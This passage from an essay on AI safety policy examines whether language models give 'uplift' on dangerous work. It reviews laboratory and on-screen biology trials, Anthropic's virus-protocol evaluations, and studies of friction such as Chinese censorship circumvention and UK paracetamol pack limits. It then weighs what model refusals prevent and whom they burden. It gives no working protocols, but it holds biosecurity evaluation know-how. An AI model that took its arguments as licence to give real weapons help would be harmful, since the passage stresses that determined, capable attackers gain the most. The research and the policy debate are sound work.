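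A written plan also doesn't show that someone could achieve the result, because they can copy a good plan from a model without being able to carry out any of it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks, which ranged from using a pipette accurately to growing human cells. Together the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous virus.

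The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked the internet-only group from using email, messaging and every AI tool the researchers knew of. Participants received a goal for each task but no teaching or instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

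The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). But that comparison excludes 25 people after random assignment, and the analysis did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one task could have shown a benefit by chance.

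Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead reduce success by about a quarter, though the estimated probability that it helps at all is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

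They also divided the four tasks after the pipetting one into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because only people who get through the early steps can complete the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to recur at every later step.

In the control group, 93% failed to complete the full sequence even though they had textbooks, scientific papers, YouTube and about 150 hours, so the fact that information is public doesn't mean that people can use it. But most of the control group did learn to grow cells, which many biologists expect people to learn from a mentor. The models didn't improve the main result, so a defender can fairly say that in mid-2025 they gave most novices little or no help in completing the whole workflow.

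### What the trial could have missed

The finding of no significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

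The trial was weaker than the researchers had planned because they chose its size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Biologists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) expected lower rates, 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were too high for both groups, and both implied that the models would more than double the success rate.

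The researchers also wrongly predicted where AI would help. They had assumed that it would add 5 percentage points to the success rate for growing cells and 27 points for assembling DNA, which involves choosing among known DNA sequences on a computer. In the trial, the models seemed to help with growing cells, but slightly fewer people finished the DNA task with them than without them. Intuition about which steps a language model makes easier is evidently not a good substitute for a trial.

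Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' views on biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That figure would follow if a quarter of the risk came from people like the participants, since 0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but they clearly did not think that a ratio measured on novices applies directly to the world's total risk.

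### Wrong advice and poor use of the models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that something other than a lack of tacit knowledge had stopped the novices. Many people had taken the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. The paper looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting any work by hand.

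By the new count, 29 people in the AI group started with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made it look as if most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

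The 41% success rate may be too high for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. If it did apply to all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, about 25 of them would have succeeded with perfect advice, instead of 12. Bad advice may therefore have prevented up to about half of the AI group's possible successes on this task. The remaining failures would still have come from the practical work.

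Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The tie in 2025 was therefore partly due to unreliable models, and a repeat with newer ones could well find more uplift. How much more is uncertain, because the reanalysis did not include a new laboratory trial with novices.

The participants also underused the models. Everyone had received four hours of training in using them, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. People who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models helped them, while people in the internet-only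 group became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Two earlier small laboratory pilots had the opposite problem to Hong's trial. Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory tasks in 2024 and saw no sign of uplift, because nearly everyone did well, including those with only the internet.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the other pilot, in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein there. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. The paper's totals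 after a second attempt do not add up for the internet-only group, and experts had helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is best treated as a trial run of the method.

The pilot's qualitative observations are more useful than its numerical results. An earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no such button. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

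Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, to leave room for uplift to show. Hong's trial suggests that this advice is incomplete, because hardly anyone could complete its core tasks with or without a model, and so the trial lost most of its power. A task of moderate difficulty is more informative. The Los Alamos paper also proposes splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would help with hard tasks because one early mistake would no longer remove someone from the rest of the data.

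### Larger gains on a screen

Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and programming tasks from eight tests, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

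That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large effect, and it shows that the control group's searching could not make up for the lack of a model on these questions. On the virology troubleshooting test described earlier, for example, novices with models scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%.

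AI-assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on several of the tests. Ten people supplied all the novice answers on six of the eight tests, sometimes working with a model and sometimes without. Switching keeps differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but ten people are a narrow sample. They were also paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so some may have given up sooner than a determined person would.

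The exception was a long virology exercise, on which people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was the only task for which both groups received the published paper that the answer depended on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant participants no longer had to find the right source, only interpret it.

This is the closest any of these trials comes to the case in OpenAI's exception, where the user already has the text. If the explanation is right, the models may have helped on the other tasks mainly by finding and selecting material, and a model adds less once somebody has the right document. But it would be rash to base a policy on this result, because it comes from only 15 people and their instructions left out a required part of the exercise.

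Models may also help people correct their mistakes. An AI system that classified the participants' written responses estimated that access to models made correcting a major error 37 percentage points more common, while independent research did not change significantly. The participants themselves mostly valued the models for explanations and for finding information, and only 12% named error detection as the most useful help. People may therefore underrate the help that improves their answers most, although the 37-point estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 6 to 67.

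### Why the bench is different

On-screen tests require only an answer, which a model can often produce without the user. The best model working alone usually did better than the novices who used models. On a molecular biology test, models alone averaged 0.492 and assisted novices averaged 0.253, so the novices must often have failed to get the right answer from the model or not trusted it when they got it. Most novices tried to check what the models told them, but those who deferred more tended to do better.

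In a laboratory, the user has to carry out the model's answer rather than just submit it, and a novice also has the difficulties already described in noticing and reporting what went wrong.

The trials also used different participants and scored different things, so the difference between a ratio of about 3.5 for on-screen tasks and 1.42 for laboratory work does not isolate the gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it. But both trials used models from about the same period, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain most of the difference in ratios.

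### Trials with trained scientists

Studying novices makes sense if the worry is that AI lets many more people attempt something dangerous. But in the invented five-step chain, the same ratio gave a specialist a much larger gain in percentage points than a novice. The evidence about trained people still consists of written work.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. The biologists with the model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the internet-only group, a statistically significant difference.

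A protocol can earn most of the marks and still be useless. Anthropic's graders checked for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those written with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol in either group had two. None of the protocols would work if followed exactly as written, so the uplift in actual success would be zero.

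That changes if the reader can find and fix the errors. Suppose a team of specialists has an even chance of catching and fixing each fatal error. A protocol with four of them then works one time in 16, and a protocol with seven works one time in 128. The better protocol would give that team an eightfold uplift, but the same improvement in marks would not help a novice who can catch none of the errors.

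Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 fatal errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. The biologists' training apparently added little to what the model wrote, although the model produced only five protocols alone.

Scientists who tested the model in a separate exercise often said that it helped most where they knew least. One of them pointed out that it may only have seemed more helpful there, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. A controlled trial avoids this problem because it compares what people produced, whereas a survey records how helpful the model seemed.

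In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that seven chemists with the model did significantly better in a chemistry trial than three with only the internet. The control group was so small that one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the comparison a good deal.

The report's most striking result came from a trial with no internet-only group. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. If specialist knowledge made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in five, so the result is compatible with Anthropic's view that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But the trial can't show how much the model contributed, because nobody worked without it.

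To fill that gap, Anthropic asked graders how long the work would have taken without AI, and they estimated 40 to 95 working days. That may be right, but experts also forecast what people could do without AI in Hong's trial, and their forecasts were about twice the actual result.

| Trial | Participants | What the trial measured | With a model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
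| Hong and colleagues | The same | Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | just over 17% | about 5% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 18 biologists | Marks for a written protocol | 0.64 | 0.37 |

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares experienced biologists with and without AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes the nearest evidence, which is indirect. It is a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report covers ordinary research, and AI may have become more helpful since.

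A trial with experts would be hard to organise because there are few of them, their time is expensive and they differ widely in skill. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without. Researchers could then compare each expert's two results, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices. They could also record how long each task took, since an expert may succeed at both and only work faster with the model.

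### How the baseline moves

"Internet only" is less simple to define than it was a few years ago, because Google now puts an AI-written answer above many search results. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out, and Hong and colleagues blocked the answers. Both control groups therefore searched the internet in a way that most people no longer do.

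Signature Science (2026), a company that designs such trials, quotes a definition from a RAND-led study, which says researchers measure the effects of AI "relative to a status quo". The status quo changes every year, and the measured uplift changes with it. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with a search engine that doesn't give AI answers, 16% with one that does, and 20% with a chatbot. The chatbot doubles the success rate compared with the first search engine, but raises it by only a quarter compared with the one that gives AI answers.

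Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company deciding whether to refuse a request needs the second, because a refused user will go back to today's search engine. Anyone who wants to know what AI as a whole has changed needs the first. If a company uses the second figure to argue that the material was already available, it is counting some of another AI model's output as available material, and California's SB 53 excludes that kind of source from the comparison.

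Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift against what people could have achieved with the tools of 2023, which keeps the baseline from rising with each release. But a control group in 2026 can't recreate the conditions of 2023. Even if participants don't use a chatbot during the trial, their web searches turn up newer papers and pages that AI helped to write, and they may remember things that a chatbot taught them last year.

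Keeping AI away from a control group is also getting harder. In Hong's supervised laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. In a study that people do at home, many more might use AI without noticing, because it is built into the search engine and perhaps the word processor. This would reduce the measured uplift.

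The best solution is probably to give one group a search engine stripped of AI, a second group the ordinary search engine of the day, and a third group the model. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the baseline has changed, and later trials could keep the first group's conditions the same. This design needs 50% more participants than a two-group trial, which is a serious drawback when a trial lasts eight weeks.

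### How to test one transformation

All these trials test whole assistants. A participant can ask a model to translate a paper, summarise it, correct a plan, explain a failure and suggest what to try next. Any of these could produce a gain, and bad advice could cancel out the benefit of a useful translation, leaving the two groups tied. The results therefore provide almost no evidence on whether translation alone, or summary alone, gives meaningful uplift. Guidroz and colleagues' study of simplified texts came closer to testing a single transformation, because participants received only a rewritten passage, but it measured whether they could answer questions about the passage.

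A trial of a single transformation could use a harmless procedure, such as dyeing wool to an exact shade. The source would be an old Hungarian manual with long digressions and two known misprints. Participants would have no experience of dyeing and read no Hungarian, and all would get the same equipment, the same day to work in and a search engine without AI answers. One group would get the manual as it is, and a second would also get a free translation program. A third would get a translation that an AI model prepared in advance and a bilingual dyer checked to make sure it kept the misprints. A fourth would get the same translation with the misprints corrected, and a fifth would get a one-page list of steps drawn from the uncorrected translation, including the misprints.

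No participant may talk to the model, so the groups differ only in the text or translation tool they receive. If the third group does better than the second, the model's translation adds something to what a free program provides. The fourth group's lead over the third measures the effect of correction, and the fifth group's lead over the third measures the effect of selection. Someone who doesn't know which group dyed which wool uses a colour meter to determine who succeeded.

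The manual has to be moderately difficult. If 20% of people succeed with the free program and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, they need about 80 people in each group, or about 400 in all. Detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, which is also a doubling, would take about 360 in each group. A day of dyeing costs far less than eight weeks of laboratory work, so the smaller version is realistic.

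Repeating the trial with trained dyers would test whether translation alone is enough for a specialist, as the invented five-step chain suggested. Correcting the misprints should help them less, since some would notice the errors themselves.

The results could show which transformations help a reader most, and whether that ranking differs between beginners and specialists. They would not measure the risk of translating any particular dangerous document, because the trial's subject is wool rather than weapons. The researchers would also have to record the exact version of the free translation program, because many such programs now run on AI models and an update during the trial could change the baseline.

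## Effort as a barrier

The volunteers in Hong's laboratory trial had agreed to attend up to 39 sessions, and most of them kept coming. Outside a trial, many people who could do something tedious never start, or they give up at the first nuisance. A trial that measures ability can therefore miss one effect of a model, sparing people work they could have done but wouldn't have bothered with. A refused user could usually paste the page into another program, but that doesn't establish how many would.

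Nobody appears to have tested this with dangerous documents. The most useful evidence comes from Chinese internet censorship and British painkillers. In both cases, people faced a small obstacle that they could get around fairly easily.

### Free access to blocked news

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including those of the BBC and *The New York Times*. In 2015, no Chinese law explicitly regulated the tools for getting around it, and they cost between nothing and $25 a month. Even so, only about 5% of urban residents actively used them, according to a survey that year.

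Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, report an experiment in which they gave students such a tool for free. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. Of these, 331 already had a tool, and they randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups (described in a draft of the paper, Chen and Yang 2018). One group of 313 got free access for 18 months, and another of 650 got the same access plus four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 got only the encouragement, and the remaining 185 students got neither. The tool was one of the best on the market, took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself.

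Only 55% of the students given access alone ever activated the tool for bypassing censorship, despite repeated reminders. The researchers had also given 100 students a free account with a video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week, so students were evidently reading the messages. About a quarter of those who activated the censorship tool hardly used it afterwards. Of the rest, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. That is at most about 2% of the group (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05), or six students out of 313.

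The encouragement came in two phases. For two months, newsletters told students about blocked news sites and how differently they covered sensitive events, but the newsletters had almost no effect. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *Times*' Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool went from spending almost no time on the site to 5.6 minutes a week. In the year after the payments ended, the encouraged group spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than the group with access alone, even counting everyone who never activated the tool as zero. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it.

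Very little happened when the researchers removed the obstacles, so this experiment doesn't prove that small obstacles are powerful. Most of the students weren't interested enough to read foreign news even when it was free. Chen and Yang's preferred explanation is that students underestimated how much they would learn from it. Fewer than 1% were unaware of the censorship, and fear is an unlikely explanation if $2.50 could overcome it.

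The result should reassure people who worry about everyone with access to a chatbot, since most users have no use for a translated weapons manual and will never ask for one. It is less reassuring about people who do ask, because they have already shown some interest and so probably resemble the encouraged students more than the others. But even in the encouraged group, about 31% never took the minute needed to set up the tool, so people won't necessarily all use a way round a refusal just because it is that quick.

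The newsletters weren't enough, although they did what Yang calls for in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019): "tell people where to look". Students came back only after they had visited the site and, presumably, found it worth reading. If people treat chatbots the same way, one useful answer to an idle question may do more to sustain someone's interest than a list of sources would. The experiment can't establish that, because planning an attack isn't an ordinary habit like reading the news.

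### Censorship as a tax

In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, gives a broader account of why such weak censorship works. She describes much of it as a tax on information, meaning that the information takes extra time, money or trouble to get. She told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that most internet users are impatient, so making one source slightly easier to reach and another slightly harder can have a big effect on what they read. This fits Chen and Yang's results, because a small tax is enough when people put a low value on the information.

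According to Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, the people who make the effort to get around the censorship are overwhelmingly 35 or younger, and they tend to have degrees, speak fluent English, have spent time abroad and follow international politics. The government can tolerate these people getting through because it mainly needs to keep the majority away, and it learns which minority to watch. For a barrier against weapons or attacks, the same pattern is close to the worst outcome, since the people who get through are the most capable and motivated.

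The extra effort also stops deterring people when they suddenly care more about getting the information. Downloads of circumvention tools jumped in 2015 after a chemical explosion in the city of Tianjin, when people were desperate for news. They also jumped in 2014, when the Chinese government blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Many of those users only wanted to see pictures of pop stars again, but once they were over the firewall, they soon moved on to banned political material.

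Roberts thinks conspicuous censorship can backfire because people can see that the government is hiding something. Chen and Yang saw a small example in April 2016, when some of their students noticed that China had blocked *The Economist* and began spending significantly more time on it. A chatbot's refusal is conspicuous in the same way, but a badly scanned page in a foreign language puts people off without any sign that someone intended it to.

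### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, shops could sell in one pack. Deaths from overdoses had been rising. Anybody could still buy more at a second shop, but many overdose patients said in interviews that they had acted on impulse and used what was already in the house.

*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) compares suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in England and Wales with the number predicted from the trend before 1998. It estimates 17 fewer deaths per quarter (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a fall of 43%, or 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years. This estimate depends on assuming that deaths would otherwise have kept rising. Without that assumption, the fall is still 35%.

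The number of people coming to hospital after a non-fatal overdose did not fall. The limit therefore seems to have saved lives by making overdoses less often fatal, probably without making them much rarer.

Not everyone accepts that the limit was responsible. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) point out in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly over the period. The death rate for paracetamol peaked at 8.8 per million in 1997, the year before the law, and had fallen to 5.3 by 2004. They found little evidence of any effect beyond a general decline.

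Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that the same regulations covered aspirin, so aspirin deaths should have fallen similarly if the regulations worked. Doctors had also been changing which antidepressants they prescribed, which could have affected deaths from those drugs. The other two of Morgan's four comparisons were with deaths from compound medicines containing paracetamol and with suicides that did not involve drugs. Deaths from paracetamol alone fell significantly more than either when the law came in. The data therefore support the law more strongly than Morgan and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

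Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for the 25% fall in other drug deaths, and their estimate barely changed. But studies in Scotland, which had the same law, found no effect on deaths. The sudden drop in England and Wales also disappears if one dates the change to January 1998, when the new packs began to appear, although a significant overall reduction remains. The limit probably saved lives, but perhaps not as many as 765, and Buckley and Gunnell themselves call the effect modest.

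Not enough people seem to have switched to other methods to cancel the benefit. A 2021 review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, gives a ratio of 0.60 for paracetamol suicides after the limit and 0.98 for all other methods, where 1 means no change.

A more recent study helps explain why the second shop mattered so little. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) describes 127 patients seen at an English hospital over eight months in 2022, most of them under 25. Of the patients, 77% had used only what was already at home. The 17% who had bought the medicine for the purpose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent, averaging 11.2 against 6.8 out of a possible 38. Most of the patients had therefore never faced the choice between one shop and two, and smaller packs could help them only by reducing the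 amount already at home.

The limit was less effective against people who went out to buy tablets. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study in which, three years after the rules took effect, 46% of overdose patients had bought tablets in a way that broke the spirit of the rules. A small pack also doesn't treat whatever caused the crisis. A 2026 Australian study, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, supports smaller packs because they limit impulsive overdoses, but describes them as unlikely to prevent repeat self-harm, for which it recommends care after patients leave hospital.

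### Which people friction stops

Friction can prevent harm because the person loses interest or reconsiders, or because somebody else steps in. In *Bangladesh and India ban toxic pesticide to boost suicide prevention* (2026), the World Health Organization gives both as reasons for restricting dangerous products. Suicidal thoughts are often brief, and a delay gives them time to pass.

Effort often makes people lose interest if they are curious, impulsive or only mildly motivated. The two boys in Massachusetts who burned themselves following online instructions might well have given up if the page had been in a foreign language. Effort also discourages criminals who weigh the work against the profit, which is probably one reason attackers ignore most published software flaws. But a group that has already worked on a plan for months won't abandon it over an hour of translation, and if it has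 its own translator, the translation won't delay the plan.

The risk of being interrupted by others depends on how long the preparation takes and how many people notice it, however determined the planner is. Suppose that each week of preparation carries a 3% chance that a neighbour, a shopkeeper or the police will notice. The chance of discovery is about 26% over ten weeks (1 − 0.97¹⁰), but only about 6% if a model cuts the work to two. Longer preparation can therefore hinder even determined people, provided they would have needed the ten weeks without the model. Translating a document at home is less likely to be noticed than buying materials or testing a device, so saving an hour of reading lowers the risk of discovery less than saving an hour on those tasks.

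Removing an obstacle can matter even when uplift is close to zero. A student who could have installed a free tool, or a patient who could have walked to a second shop, gains almost no ability when the obstacle disappears, but more students and patients may go ahead. Both premises of the already-available argument can therefore be true of every user even when removing the obstacle leads to more attempts.

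### From news and medicines to planned violence

Neither body of evidence carries over easily to violence. Reading a newspaper is harmless, and students who didn't bother lost nothing they valued at the time. An overdose is usually a private act that requires no skill, and it often happens only hours or minutes after the person forms the intention. Planned violence, almost by definition, follows an intention that has lasted for a while, so many people who were going to change their minds have done so before they would ask a model for anything.

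Skill matters as much as impulsiveness. Suppose a thousand people ask a model for help with the same dangerous procedure. 950 are curious, or angry for an evening, and 50 are determined. The model refuses, which adds an hour of work. That makes 80% of the first group give up but only 2% of the second, so the refusal stops 761 people.

Suppose the procedure is difficult, so that a determined person has a one-in-five chance of carrying it out and each of the others has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The refusal then lowers the expected number of successes from 10.95 to 9.99, or by about 9%, because nearly everyone who gave up would have failed anyway. If the procedure is so easy that everybody has the same chance, the same refusal prevents 76% of the harm.

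The painkiller limit is close to the easy case, which is why a small obstacle could save many lives. Biological weapons are close to the difficult case, since most people who lose interest would never have got through the laboratory work. Many other forms of violence fall in between. An angry teenager with access to a weapon needs little skill, but his mood may pass, so delay could be valuable. Another evening of searching would probably not have deterred Livelsberger, who had already rented a truck.

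The example also shows why a company shouldn't judge its safeguards by how many people stop asking, because most of those who stop were the least likely to hurt anybody. The company learns little from that number about the other 50. The example's figures for how many of them give up or succeed are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### The cost to everyone else

Friction doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for wanting something, and it costs some people far more than others. The Beijing students who already had a way round the firewall came from significantly richer and better-connected families than the rest. They made up 22% of the sample at the elite university and 3.4% at the lower-ranked one. When the experiment did get students to read foreign news, it changed the views of those from poorer families the most, perhaps because they had fewer other ways of hearing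 it. (Chen and Yang advise caution about such comparisons, since they tested many subgroups.)

Refusals by AI models would probably also do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives. A professor who wants to know what an old Hungarian report says about a toxic compound can ask a colleague or pay a translator. A cleaner whose employer stores the compound in the basement can't easily do either. If a model refuses to help them, the professor is delayed by a day, but the cleaner never learns what the report says. The same goes for someone who left school early and needs a plain summary of a technical warning. People who face the most friction stand to gain the most when a model removes it, whether or not they mean well.

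A further objection is that nobody chose language barriers or muddled pages as a way to protect the public. The painkiller limit, by contrast, began as a government agency's recommendation with a stated purpose, and researchers could argue for years over national death figures to find out whether it worked. A language barrier is also unrelated to how dangerous the content is. An English speaker who can't read Hungarian will find a Hungarian recipe for wool dye as hard to read as one for poison, while a Hungarian speaker can read both.

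This is a good reason not to require companies to preserve existing friction, but it doesn't justify removing friction without considering the results. An unplanned barrier may still save lives, and sometimes it protects people with little money or power, for instance when the effort of piecing together scattered facts keeps a stalker from finding someone's home. But whoever wants to keep such a barrier should have to defend it as they would a new rule, by showing whom it stops, how much harm those people could otherwise do, and whom else it burdens.

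A deliberate rule can also distribute its burdens more sensibly than an accidental barrier can. British pharmacies may sell larger packs of paracetamol than supermarkets, so people in constant pain can still buy enough. China mostly leaves circumvention tools alone, presumably because so many businesses depend on them. AI companies already switch off some filters for approved security researchers, and they could do the same for content moderators and court translators. But approval generally requires an employer who can vouch for the applicant, so it would usually exclude a volunteer who translates letters for her neighbours.

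## Scattered public facts about one person

When public facts about a person are scattered, the effort of gathering them can protect that person. American lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity", a phrase the federal government used in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case about one man's criminal record. The people who wanted the record argued, in effect, that the information in it was already available.

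### The FBI's file on Charles Medico

A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' access to information, asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had described the family's company as dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The requesters sued in 1979. The FBI released the files of three of the Medicos after they died, but it would not release any file on the fourth, Charles.

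At the time of the ruling, the FBI held "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, compiled from reports by police forces across the country. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. The requesters wanted only the parts of Medico's that contained "matters of public record". They argued that those events had been public from the start, so he had almost no privacy interest in a federal list of them. An appeals court largely agreed.

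All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted against the requesters. John Paul Stevens wrote in the main opinion that a computerised summary in one place was vastly different from what someone might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations". (Ten years earlier, *The Progressive* had defended its hydrogen bomb article by saying that any diligent seeker could find the same data. Stevens treated the need for diligence as a reason to withhold the file.)

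He pointed out that the government had spent public money preparing and indexing these files, which would have made little sense if the facts were freely available. The requesters also would not have needed the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. This shows that finding the facts took some effort, but not how much, since people also request things they could find in an afternoon. Better evidence was that 47 states restricted public access to criminal-history summaries even though the separate events were public.

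The justices also considered the purpose of the Act, which is to let citizens see what their government does. Medico's rap sheet would have revealed almost nothing about that. The Court held that rap sheets on private citizens are always exempt from disclosure to third parties. Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought a blanket rule went too far, because it would cover a candidate for Congress convicted of tax fraud five years earlier. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press complains that federal agencies have used the decision ever since to deny journalists records that name individuals.

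The ruling limits only what federal agencies have to hand over. A newspaper could still send reporters to every courthouse in the country and publish what they found.

### Court records online

Stevens's reasoning depended on the search being hard, and for many records it soon became easy. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* describes how court documents used to sit in back rooms, and anyone who wanted one had to visit the courthouse and ask a clerk. Wisconsin was one of the three states that already gave the public criminal-history summaries in 1989. Its courts have since put case information online, with every county included by 2008, and the site receives about a million requests a day.

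Companies sold similar access. ibiblio's *Commercial Public Records*, an early-2000s guide for journalists, lists one people-finding database at $5 per search and another at 25 cents. It calls the $5 database easy to use and says reporters love it.

The rule protecting rap sheets stayed the same even as the practical obscurity that justified it shrank. If someone has only ever been to court in Wisconsin, a stranger would now learn little from the FBI's summary that isn't on the state's website. If the person has cases in six states, the summary would still save the stranger a lot of work. Practical obscurity therefore varies from person to person and, like any other baseline, has to be checked again as tools change. Some officials have tried to restore some of it. After an early dispute in Alameda County, California, the county's court indexes reopened with some information removed, according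 to Government Technology.

All these databases work best for someone who already has a name to search for, and they are much less useful for finding out who is writing under a pseudonym.

### Why it took an investigator

Researchers have long been able to identify people from tables of data. Narayanan and Shmatikov, for example, matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Because the data is already in columns, software can look for the same film, a similar rating and a nearby date, and give more weight to obscure films.

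Forum posts are unstructured, so someone has to read hundreds of comments to find the few that reveal anything about the writer. These clues are often indirect. A complaint about the school run implies that the writer has children, and a joke about a flooded bridge may indicate their town. The reader then has to work out where the same facts might appear under a real name, search there, and judge whether a candidate who fits five details but contradicts a sixth is the right person.

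Lynn Peterson, who had searched public records since 1989, called the work "a craft that you can only learn through experience" in LLRX's *Super Searchers Go To the Source* (2002). Skilled searchers are expensive, so investigators mostly reserved this work for important targets.

### The 2026 deanonymisation study

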